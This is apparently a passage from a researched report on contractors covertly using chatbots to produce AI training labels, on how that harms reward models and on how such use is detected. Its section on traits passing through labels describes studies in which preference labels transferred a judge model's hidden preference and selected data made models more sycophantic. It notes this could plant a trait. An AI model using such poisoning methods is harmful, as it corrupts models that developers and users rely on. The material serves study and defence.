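This bias matters when a developer compares its new model with a competitor's, or with a version trained on different data. Suppose OpenAI asked contractors to compare answers from its own model and Google's, and some of them let ChatGPT choose. OpenAI would then overestimate how much people liked its model. If the developer's own model wrote both answers, the judge is equally related to each, so the bias shouldn't favour either one. The preference for length and polish, by contrast, can affect any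 pair of answers.

### Five raters and one chatbot

A common defence against bad labels is to have several people judge the same item and take the majority. This works because honest people tend to make different mistakes. Suppose five raters each pick the wrong one of two answers 30% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are wrong:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

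So five people who are each wrong on 30% of items produce a majority that is wrong on only about 16%.

If three of the five raters copy their choices from one chatbot, which is also wrong 30% of the time, they always outvote the other two. The majority is then wrong on 30% of items, and the developer gets only the chatbot's opinion after paying for five. Two copiers are enough to raise the error rate to about 22%, because when their chatbot is wrong, only one of the three honest raters has to make a mistake for the wrong answer to win.

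Inter-annotator agreement, the usual measure of quality, would rise at the same time. Two independent raters in this example agree on 58% of items, because they are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. With three copiers, average agreement between pairs of raters rises to about 71%, so a vendor that rewarded high agreement would be rewarding the copiers.

The result depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If it were wrong on only 10% of items, three copiers would lower the majority's error rate from 16% to 10%. A chatbot could well be that accurate on questions with a definite answer. For a preference label, though, a wrong choice is one that people wouldn't have made, and the developer buys human labels because it doesn't know what people would choose.

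Using different chatbots wouldn't restore the independence of the judgments. Zhang and colleagues note that models trained on similar data can make correlated errors, so their answers may agree more closely than the correct answer alone would explain. The same problem affects datasets in which only one person judges each pair. A reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so independent mistakes largely cancel out, but a shared bias toward long answers doesn't because it pushes the reward model in the same direction each time.

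### How many wrong labels can a reward model tolerate?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on a public dataset with the preferred and rejected answers randomly swapped in between 0% and 50% of pairs. At 10%, the share of test pairs that the smaller reward model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most quality checks to detect. The average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model (86 million parameters) and about 33% for the larger one (2 billion).

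A reward gap can shrink without changing which answer ranks higher, so a smaller gap is less alarming than it may appear. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 95% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of 2.94. If someone flips 16% of the labels at random, A wins only about 81% of the recorded comparisons, which corresponds to a difference of 1.42. The gap is about half its original size, but A still ranks well above B.

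Errors did much more damage on pairs with small reward gaps. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the largest gaps left the reward model largely intact, while choosing those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed its signal.

Wu then tested whether bad labels lead to worse answers. For each of 200 prompts, a model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the best. With half the labels swapped, its picks scored no higher than random ones on a reward model trained on clean labels. Yet the corrupted reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

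A label copied from a chatbot often matches the one the contractor would have given. If contractors copied 20% of the labels from a chatbot that disagreed with them 30% of the time, only 6% of the labels would be swapped. Going by Wu's experiment, random errors in 6% of the labels would do little damage. But a chatbot's disagreements with people are unlikely to be random. They probably cluster on close pairs, where a difference in length or polish can decide the choice, and favour the same kinds of answer each time. Such errors could do considerably more damage, though Wu's experiment can't show how much more, because swapping every close pair is a more extreme error than any chatbot is likely to make.

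### Traits that pass through labels

Preference labels can pass a judge's hidden trait to the model trained on them, even though each label records only one bit of information. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write five continuations for each of many number lists. A copy of that model, instructed to love cats, served as the judge. The researchers calculated how much more likely each continuation was under this instruction than under a neutral one, then labelled the highest-scoring continuation as preferred and the lowest as rejected. The neutral model's preference for cats increased after training on these pairs, and decreased when the researchers reversed the labels. The effect was weaker for pandas.

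Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar when a judge's scores served directly as the reward. They detected a transfer in 17 of 48 set-ups, but the shifts were small, roughly a 7% change in the relative likelihood of naming one animal over another. They detected none when the judge came from a different model family.

Contractors are unlikely to reproduce these effects by accident. They ask a chatbot which answer is better, whereas Magistrali and colleagues, like Kim and Choi, scored each text by how probable it was under the judge, which extracts far more detail than a verdict in words. The effects don't always require a shared base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that carefully selected subsets of an ordinary preference dataset made several different models more sycophantic (inclined to flatter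 the user). Someone who wanted to plant such a trait might therefore manage it through labels alone, but a contractor trying to finish early has no reason to select the data this way.

### Losing an independent check

None of these experiments measured covert chatbot use by contractors, so their results can't be used to estimate the damage to a commercial model. But they suggest that the purpose of a label matters as much as the number of labels affected. A few copied labels will probably have little effect among hundreds of thousands of training labels, but they could change the result in the much smaller sets that developers use to test their models and judges.

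Suppose a developer wants to know whether its LLM judge can replace contractors, so it compares the judge's choices with 1,000 contractor labels. Honest contractors would agree with the judge 70% of the time. If contractors secretly copied 200 labels from the same judge, all 200 would match, and measured agreement would rise to 76%. The judge would seem closer to human opinion than it is, and the developer would have a stronger reason to buy fewer human labels next time.

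## How is chatbot-written text recognised in a batch of contractor work?

Texts from one chatbot usually resemble one another in wording, structure and content more than texts by different people do. This makes chatbot use easier to recognise in a batch of contractor work than in a single piece. One chatbot-written critique can read like the work of a competent person, but a vendor with fifty critiques can see that thirty of them open with the same compliment.

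### Why a chatbot's answers resemble one another

A language model could write the story about the wise frog in countless ways, but training makes most of them very unlikely. In the last step of RLHF, developers usually want answers with high rewards from a model that stays close to the one they started with. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward:

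P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) × e^(r/β)

Here r is the reward, and a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. Suppose the old model opened half its frog stories with "Once upon a time" and half with "The frog was late", and the reward model scores the first kind 0.5 higher. With β at 0.1, the first opening becomes e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the second, so the new model uses it in more than 99% of its stories. Real training only approximates this solution, but the example shows how a slight preference among contractors can become a habit in nearly every answer.

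Training narrows some aspects of a model's writing more than others. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites research finding that training models to follow instructions increased the variety of their vocabulary but reduced the variety of their sentence structures and meanings. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. Each model acquired its own habits of layout and phrasing while learning from demonstrations. Training on preferences then made the content of their answers more similar, reducing the average distance in meaning from 0.252 to 0.172.

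Chatbot-written answers are also similar because everyone on a project works from the same instructions, and the contractors who use chatbots choose among the same few. If thirty contractors paste the same task into ChatGPT, the vendor receives thirty answers from one source, even if the contractors have never met.

### One river and forty rivers

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river.

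One river metaphor is weak evidence that a contractor used a chatbot, because people have made the same comparison since antiquity. Suppose 20% of people would choose it. A chatbot is then four times as likely as a person to choose it, but if only one contractor in 20 uses a chatbot, there is still an 83% chance that a person wrote it. Many river metaphors in one batch are much stronger evidence. If 50 people wrote independently, the chance that 40 or more of them would choose a river is less than one in a billion.

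The 20% figure is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. If 80% of people writing unaided would choose a river, 40 rivers in a batch of 50 would be unremarkable. A vendor therefore has to know what honest people write for the same task before it can call a batch suspiciously uniform. Even then, the uniformity doesn't show which contractors used a chatbot. If 25 of the 50 were honest, about five of them would have chosen a river too, and the metaphor alone wouldn't distinguish them from the contractors who cheated.

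### Words, punctuation and structure

The signs that reviewers on OpenAI projects look for, such as repeated words and too many em dashes, are also easier to interpret in bulk. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) studied peer reviews for AI conferences. In the reviews for ICLR 2024, a sentence was 34.7 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and 11.2 times as likely to contain "intricate". A single reviewer might use "meticulous" by chance, but thousands of reviewers are very unlikely to adopt it in the same year without a common influence.

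Longer matches are stronger evidence, because two people are less likely to produce them by chance. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked models to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". When asked for a motto about success and wealth, two Qwen models both gave "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

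The motto also uses parallel structure, the repetition of a grammatical pattern, in this case three two-word commands. Copywriters often do this, but it becomes suspicious when many contractors use the same pattern at the same point in their answers.

The beginnings and endings of answers are especially useful for telling chatbots apart. Qiu and colleagues compared answers from 18 models to 279 requests using 25 measures, including one for stock openings. The average mismatch in openings was 0.07 between two answers from the same model and 0.32 between answers from different models, nearly as high as the 0.36 for random pairs of answers. Punctuation was less distinctive, with average differences of 0.05 within a model, 0.13 between models and 0.20 for random pairs.

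A shared opening therefore suggests that several contractors used the same chatbot. It is weaker evidence that they used a chatbot at all, since Qiu and colleagues compared the models only with one another and didn't measure how often people open answers the same way.

### Repeated ideas

The ideas in an answer are harder to disguise than a stock opening, which a contractor can delete in seconds. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people on two tasks. The first was commenting on student essays, which is close to writing a critique for a developer. The human examples were 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. The second was writing mathematics exercises, and the human examples were 1,477 problems from a published curriculum.

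The models mostly did what people already did most often. They made direct corrections in 56% of their comments, compared with 25% for the teachers, and rarely asked students to connect ideas from different parts of an essay. In mathematics, 81% of the models' problems required only a calculation, compared with about 49% of the human-written ones. A batch of chatbot-written critiques could therefore repeat the same kinds of criticism, even if each contractor reworded the text.

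Liang and colleagues found a related pattern in submitted peer reviews. For each paper, they compared the review closest in content to the average of all its reviews with the one furthest away. The closest reviews had a higher estimated share of AI-written sentences. This suggests that the uniformity remains after whatever editing reviewers do, though it doesn't prove that a chatbot made any particular review conventional. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, the summaries that a classifier attributed to chatbots were also more alike than the others.

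### Measuring similarity between answers

To compare answers by content, researchers turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers produced by a language model. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts usually score close to 0.

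Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose three contractors known to be honest write critiques of the same story, with embeddings (3, 4, 0), (4, 0, 3) and (0, 5, 0). Multiplying the first two embeddings number by number and adding the products gives 12. Each of these two vectors has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 12/(5 × 5), or 0.48. The critiques in a suspect batch have embeddings (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1).

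| Batch | Similarity of each pair | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Known human | 0.48, 0.80, 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Suspect | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 | 0.89 |

The honest batch contains one fairly similar pair, so two similar critiques aren't alarming by themselves. In the suspect batch, all the critiques are similar to one another. A vendor can also give the task to several chatbots and compare each submission with their answers. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) used this method on survey responses.

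This comparison works best when contractors have answered the same request. Often they haven't, and differences in topic then outweigh everything else. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different requests had an average similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different ones. A vendor using an ordinary embedding would therefore see almost no sign that one chatbot had written a whole batch of demonstrations on different subjects.

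Embeddings trained to capture style can show differences between human and chatbot writing that may not appear in embeddings of meaning. *emb-diversity* (2026), which introduces a tool for measuring variety in datasets, compares about 800 human essays with about 800 chatbot essays on the same topics. The average distance in meaning between essays was nearly the same for people (0.825) and chatbots (0.824). The average distance in style was 0.348 for people but only 0.089 for chatbots.

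### How much more uniform are chatbots than people?

Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. By comparison, random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

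Those random pairs mostly answered different requests, so comparing against them makes the chatbots look more uniform than they are. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined answers from 43 of the models that Jiang's team had tested, looking at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the reported uniformity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since the original same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

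Neither team had human answers for comparison. Tan and colleagues did, and they found a smaller but consistent gap between humans and models. The teachers' comments on student essays had an average similarity of 0.246, compared with 0.312 to 0.369 for the six models. For the mathematics problems, the human figure was 0.347 and the models ranged from 0.491 to 0.735. The gap in the comments widened when the researchers replaced quotations and suggested rewordings with neutral markers, which suggests that some of the models' apparent variety came from the students' essays.

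An average similarity score can still miss chatbot use by a minority of contractors. Suppose GPT-5.2, whose comments scored 0.369, writes 10 comments in a batch of 50, and teachers write the rest. Only 45 of the batch's 1,225 pairs consist of two GPT-5.2 comments. If all other pairs score 0.246, the average rises only to 0.251. A vendor would do better to look for small groups of unusually similar answers than to rely on the average.

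Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, compared language models' answers with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT, which avoided the risk of contaminated human data. The models' answers were more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups. Human answers used more concrete and emotional language, and more language that dehumanised other groups. Xu told Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, that people's answers usually contain "some amount of snark". A batch of opinions without a single rude or careless one may therefore deserve a closer look.

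However, these answers were simulated. When the researchers surveyed about 800 Prolific participants, the most common reason people gave for using chatbots was that they needed help expressing their thoughts. People who supply their own opinions and ask only for better wording may produce more varied answers than a model that also invents the opinions. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes creativity tests by Wenger and Kenett that have the same limitation. Models' answers were much more alike than people's, even after the researchers allowed for differences in structure, but nobody had edited the models' answers or added ideas to them.

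### One contractor's answers to many tasks

A vendor can also look for uniformity within one person's work. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) used three surveys from before 2020, so they could be confident that people had written the original answers. They gave a language model a real respondent's profile, including their writing style and level of English, and had it complete the whole survey in that person's place.

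The model's answers often looked human individually but not as a complete set. In a survey of PhD students, the shortest answer in a set was typically two words long for people and six for the model. People's answers also varied about twice as much in length as the model's. In a survey on mental health in technology jobs, people typically answered two of the open questions, while the model answered ten.

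The researchers added a fourth clue, how closely each answer resembled its question, and used all four to measure how much each respondent differed from five respondents known to be human. This gave an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.61 for the best existing detectors, which scored each answer separately. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the method detected 27.7% of the AI-completed surveys. Telling the model to skip questions and write less lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.66.

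Some of these clues would disappear in contractor work. If a project requires every field and sets a minimum length, honest contractors cannot leave blanks or submit two-word answers. Variation in length could still help if the instructions give contractors some freedom.

### Estimating the AI-written share of a collection

A developer may want to know how much of a dataset came from chatbots without accusing any particular contractor. Liang and colleagues devised a way to estimate this share, which they call α. They treat the collection as a mixture of human text, with word distribution P, and AI text, with word distribution Q:

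(1 − α) × P + α × Q

To illustrate with a single word, suppose "meticulous" appears in 1% of the sentences people write for a task and 5% of those a chatbot writes. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a new batch, the best estimate of α, the fraction of sentences written by a chatbot, is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 25%.

One word would make a very unreliable estimate, so the actual method uses all adjectives except technical terms. The researchers first count how often each adjective appears in sentences known to be human and in sentences known to be AI-written. From these counts, they calculate how probable each new sentence x would be under either source, given the adjectives it contains and those it lacks. For simplicity, they treat the adjectives as independent of one another. They then choose the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which is the value that maximises this sum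 over all its sentences:

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α) P(x) + α Q(x)]

The human examples were reviews written for the ICLR conference from 2018 to 2022. The AI examples were reviews that a language model wrote using the conference's instructions. In tests on mixtures of AI reviews and later human reviews in known proportions, the method's estimates of the AI share were off by less than 2.4 percentage points.

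The estimate for ICLR rose from 1.6% of sentences before ChatGPT to 10.6% in 2024. At NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, it rose from 1.9% to 9.1%. At EMNLP, a conference on language technology, it was 16.9%, although the researchers had no earlier reviews for comparison. Reviews for the *Nature* journals showed no significant increase. The method estimated almost 2% for reviews written before ChatGPT existed, so a vendor that got 2% for its own data couldn't rule out a true share of zero.

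The estimate, α, includes text that a chatbot wrote from a person's ideas. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only spelling and grammar in human reviews, α barely rose. When they had a model expand a human outline into a full review, the method counted the result as AI-written. A contractor who supplied every idea in a critique and let a chatbot write it up would therefore add to α.

A vendor could use the method to compare groups of submissions without identifying individual contractors. The researchers found slightly higher estimates of α for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. A vendor could similarly check whether α rose after it cut the time allowed for a task, though a rise wouldn't prove that the shorter limit caused it.

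### When honest work looks uniform

High similarity between texts may come from the assignment itself. A rubric template gives every contractor the same headings, and strict guidelines may prescribe the same terms and sentence patterns. Contractors may also imitate a sample answer in the instructions, or copy from the same website or from one another. A vendor can delete the fixed parts of a template before comparing answers, but the influence of the guidelines is harder to remove.

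No single similarity threshold would work for all tasks. In Tan and colleagues' study, essay comments by the open model Llama 3.3 70B had an average similarity of 0.343, almost the same as the 0.347 for human-written mathematics problems. A threshold that flagged this model's comments would also flag mathematics problems written by people.

People may also adopt chatbot phrasing, and contractors are more exposed to it than most because they read chatbot answers for hours at a time. In the "meticulous" example, suppose honest contractors start using the word in 1.5% of their sentences instead of 1%. A vendor relying on the old figure would estimate α at 12.5% even if no contractor had used a chatbot.

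Chatbots' writing is also changing. Qiu and colleagues compared five families of open models released between 2024 and 2026. A model's answers to the same request became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, and answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Contractors who share one chatbot may therefore be getting easier to spot, while a list of telltale words from an older or different chatbot is becoming less useful.

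Contractors can also ask a chatbot for variety. When Tan and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash write 20 varied mathematics problems at once, average similarity fell from 0.536 to 0.342, slightly below the human figure. But the variety was partly superficial, because 64% of the problems across the models they tested with such prompts still required only a calculation. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern with metaphors. Their most effective rewordings reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas.

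All of these methods depend on examples of human-written work on the same task. Researchers can use surveys and conference reviews from before ChatGPT, but a vendor has no such archive for a type of rubric it introduced last month. New examples are also hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues asked crowdworkers to answer three of the requests they had given to models, but did not use the answers as a human baseline because they suspected chatbots had written most of them.

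## Can a single text prove that its author used a chatbot?

A single text can be strong evidence that its author used a chatbot, but not proof. The best detectors now almost never flag a few hundred words of English that a person wrote without help. They are less reliable on short, edited and translated texts, which are common in contractor work. If a vendor tests enough texts, even a very accurate detector will flag some honest people's work.

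### How detectors reach a verdict

The simplest detectors test how predictable a text is to a language model. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the most basic version. The detector runs the text through a model, records the probability p that the model gave to each token before it appeared, and averages the logarithms. Researchers often convert this average into perplexity, the measure used in the experiments on model collapse:

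perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

If the four tokens in a phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the phrase's perplexity is 2.8. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.05, the perplexity is 11.9. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so a perplexity detector treats low perplexity as a sign of AI. This test needs only a language model and a cutoff, but it can flag human writing, because people write predictable sentences too. Some newer detectors, such as Binoculars, compare the probabilities that different models give to the same text.

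Trained classifiers learn from examples how human and chatbot writing differ. The company behind Pangram, a commercial detector, trains a neural network on human texts and closely matched chatbot texts, so the network can't rely on differences in topic. It also repeatedly trains the network on the human texts that are easiest to mistake for AI. This approach needs a large collection of both kinds of writing, which must be updated as new chatbots appear. Originality.ai is also a classifier. The research organisation Epoch AI says GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies within a text, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use* calls GPTZero a trained neural network.

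A watermark is a statistical signal that a chatbot's provider adds while the chatbot generates text. In one design, a secret rule marks half the vocabulary as favoured at each position, and the chatbot uses favoured words more often than chance. A person would use them about half the time. If 150 of a text's 200 words were favoured, the odds of that happening by chance would be less than one in a billion. This would come close to proof, but a vendor can check for a watermark only if the chatbot's provider has added one and allows the check. A text without a watermark could still have come from a chatbot.

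Without a watermark, a vendor has little evidence to show an accused contractor. A plagiarism checker can show the copied source, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that AI detectors have no equivalent evidence. They usually return a verdict and a probability score, and the score can be misleading about how certain the verdict is.

### Accuracy on longer texts

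Detector companies claim near-perfect accuracy, including 99.98% on AI text for Pangram and 99.39% overall for GPTZero, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Outside tests have found accuracy fairly close to these figures, at least when every text was written entirely by a human or entirely by AI.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and novels, and had four language models write matching versions. They gave each detector the cutoff that worked best on these same passages, which inflates its measured accuracy. With that cutoff, Originality.ai missed less than 5% of AI passages of any type. With an ordinary cutoff of 0.5, it missed up to 37%, depending on which model had written them. The results at 0.5 are a better guide for a vendor, which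 has to choose a cutoff before it knows which texts are AI-written.

In July 2026, Epoch AI published a test on 495 human passages of about 500 words and 297 passages that newer models wrote from a short instruction. The largest test is by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. It included 9,687 human-written English documents and compared Pangram with general-purpose models, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which the researchers simply asked for a verdict.

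| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, cutoff 0.5 | Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% |
| | Originality.ai | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | about 3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | about 3% |

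Pangram made no errors on 9,687 documents, so its actual false-positive rate on this kind of text is very probably below 0.03%. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but Jabarian and Imas, who declared no conflict of interest, also found it the most accurate detector.

Results for other detectors are less consistent. Epoch AI found that Originality.ai flagged 10% of human-written fiction. In a test by the Authors Guild, however, Originality.ai correctly recognised human writing, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. Some other tools in that test misclassified every human text.

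Good detectors can also disagree outside the laboratory. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares GPTZero with Pangram on 1,000 articles, 500 of which Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and 500 as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles. Of these, 108 were articles that Pangram labelled as AI-generated and GPTZero labelled as human. The comparison can't show which detector was right, because nobody knew who had really written the articles. But whether a contractor is accused of using a chatbot could depend on which detector the vendor had bought.

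Detection rates also fall when someone deliberately rewrites chatbot text to avoid being caught.

### Skilled human readers

Some people detect AI-written text about as well as the best software. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired readers to judge 300 English articles, half of them AI-written. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing and editing judged all 300, and their majority vote was wrong on only one, an AI-written article. In the same test, the software Pangram missed three AI-written articles and wrongly flagged three human ones.

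The readers were less reliable individually. Each wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 12% of the human articles, and one missed about 41% of the AI-written ones. Four other people, who rarely or never used chatbots for writing, did little better than chance. They flagged about half the human articles in their batch but were nearly as confident as the skilled readers. They tended to treat any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and thought correct grammar suggested a human author.

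Experience with a particular kind of document isn't enough either. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked staff at a US master's programme to rate how likely applicants' essays were to be AI-written. The staff's ratings had an AUC of 0.70, using GPTZero's classifications as the ground truth.

Reviewers on AI training projects read chatbot answers all day, so they may perform more like the skilled readers than the admissions staff. A vendor could test them on texts of known origin, but having five people read everything would be expensive. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, or $10 for a majority vote of five, while Pangram's standard price is about 38 cents for a 750-word text.

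### Short answers

A contractor's justification for choosing an answer may be only a sentence or two long. Short texts are harder to judge because a detector has fewer words to average over. If each word contributed independent evidence, the standard deviation of the average would be five times as large for 20 words as for 500.

Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately. Pangram's false-positive rate rose to between 0% and 2.5%, depending on the type of text, even with cutoffs chosen to suit the data. GPTZero's false-positive rate reached 3.3%, and it missed up to 20% of AI-written restaurant reviews. Originality.ai rejected some of the passages as too short, so they left it out of this test.

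*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* comes closer to contractor work. The researchers examined seven surveys whose answers averaged between 14 and 33 words. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any answer flagged there was probably a false positive. The researchers first asked language models whether AI had written each answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged an average of 6% of the 2021 answers, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o flagged more than 40%. Newer models are far better at this. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly identified who wrote a text's wording 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, but their documents were much longer than the survey answers, averaging 751 words.

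For their second method, the survey researchers had four models answer each question five times in advance, then measured how closely a submitted answer resembled any of these 20. They applied this method to three of the 2021 surveys. A strict similarity cutoff of 0.9 flagged one of the 643 answers, while a cutoff of 0.7 flagged 11%, so people often write short answers that are moderately similar to a chatbot's.

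At the strict cutoff, the comparison flagged 2.1% of the answers from 2023 and 2024, while GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged an average of 31% in the same surveys. Either the comparison missed most of the AI-written answers or GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged many more human answers than it had in the older surveys. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they didn't know who had used a chatbot. A near-duplicate of a chatbot's answer can be good grounds for suspicion, but a low similarity score is weak evidence of who wrote the answer.

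### Edited and translated texts

How a detector classifies an edited text depends on what its makers count as AI-written. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a language model, even though the lightest edits in one dataset changed only about 2% of the words. Under this definition, six leading models correctly classified 77–81% of such texts. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the edits exceed a certain amount, so the researchers didn't score it on these texts.

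According to Isley and colleagues, GPTZero's "AI written" label includes human text that an AI has rewritten. A contractor who wrote a critique in Spanish and had a chatbot translate it might therefore receive the same label as one who pasted the whole task into a chatbot. The label could be correct for both, but only the second contractor let the chatbot make the judgement that the developer was paying for. Both broke the rules if the project bans every use of AI, but if it allows spelling correction or translation, the label can't show which of them did. *Policies Permitting LLM Use* concludes that rules allowing AI only for polishing peer reviews can't currently be enforced.

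A contractor may also take a chatbot's ideas and put them into their own words. Desai and colleagues tested this with stories that people had written from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas in 98% of a small sample, but another leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, did so in only 30%. A detector that examines only the wording would probably classify these stories as human-written.

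A contractor who critiques a chatbot's answer may quote several sentences from it, and a detector could flag the critique because of those quotations. A vendor would need to remove them first, which might leave too little text to test.

### Writers working in a second language

The best-known evidence that detectors can be unfair comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). They ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by US eighth-grade pupils. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays but only 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the others. People writing in a second language may use a smaller range of words and sentence patterns, so a detector that relies on predictability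 can misclassify their writing as a chatbot's.

Some newer detectors appear to have largely overcome this bias against non-native writers. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, submitted between 2020 and 2025. It flagged almost none of the essays from before ChatGPT. They found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This is reassuring for essays of 250 to 500 words, but these applicants probably write better English than some contractors do. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection, reported that its detector still wrongly flagged non-native writers significantly more often than native writers on texts of under 300 words.

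Some other detectors remain unusable on such writing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing company. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rate was 0.0% for Binoculars, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT, 93% for RoBERTa and 100% for a simple predictability test. The study had no native writers for comparison, so these figures don't measure bias against non-native writers. RoBERTa also flagged most of the ordinary English passages in Jabarian and Imas's test.

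A low false-positive rate is of little use if the detector misses most AI-generated text. In Russell and colleagues' test, Binoculars detected only 10% of the unaltered articles by OpenAI's o1-pro when set to avoid false positives.

After professional human editors improved the manuscripts' English, Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while the rate for another detector, MAGE, fell from 17% to 8%. A contractor who asks a fluent friend to correct a text could therefore look more or less suspicious, depending on the detector.

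Results for English may not hold for other languages. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native writers of Czech produced less predictable text than native speakers, the reverse of the pattern in English. Desai and colleagues left all non-English texts out of their false-positive count because they suspected that some involved machine translation, so their near-zero rates don't apply to a project in Czech or Hindi.

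### From a flag to an accusation

If few contractors use AI, many of the people flagged by even an accurate detector can be innocent. Suppose 10,000 contractors each submit one text, and 2% of them, or 200 people, used AI. A detector that catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would flag 180 of the 200 who used AI. It would also flag 98 of the 9,800 honest contractors, so more than a third of the 278 people flagged would be innocent.

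At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the detector would flag only about one honest contractor. A flag would then be very strong evidence, if the rate holds for the kind of text the vendor is testing.

However, contractors submit many texts, and each one could be falsely flagged. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest contractor's chance of getting through 100 tests without a flag is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. About 63% of honest contractors, more than 6,000 people, would therefore be flagged at least once. Even at a rate of 0.01%, about 1% of them, again 98 people, would be flagged at least once.

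This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. If someone's usual style triggers a detector, it may flag that person repeatedly. In the extreme case, all the false flags at a 1% rate would fall on the same 98 people. A vendor might then take the tenth flag as confirmation of the first, even though all ten resulted from the same error.

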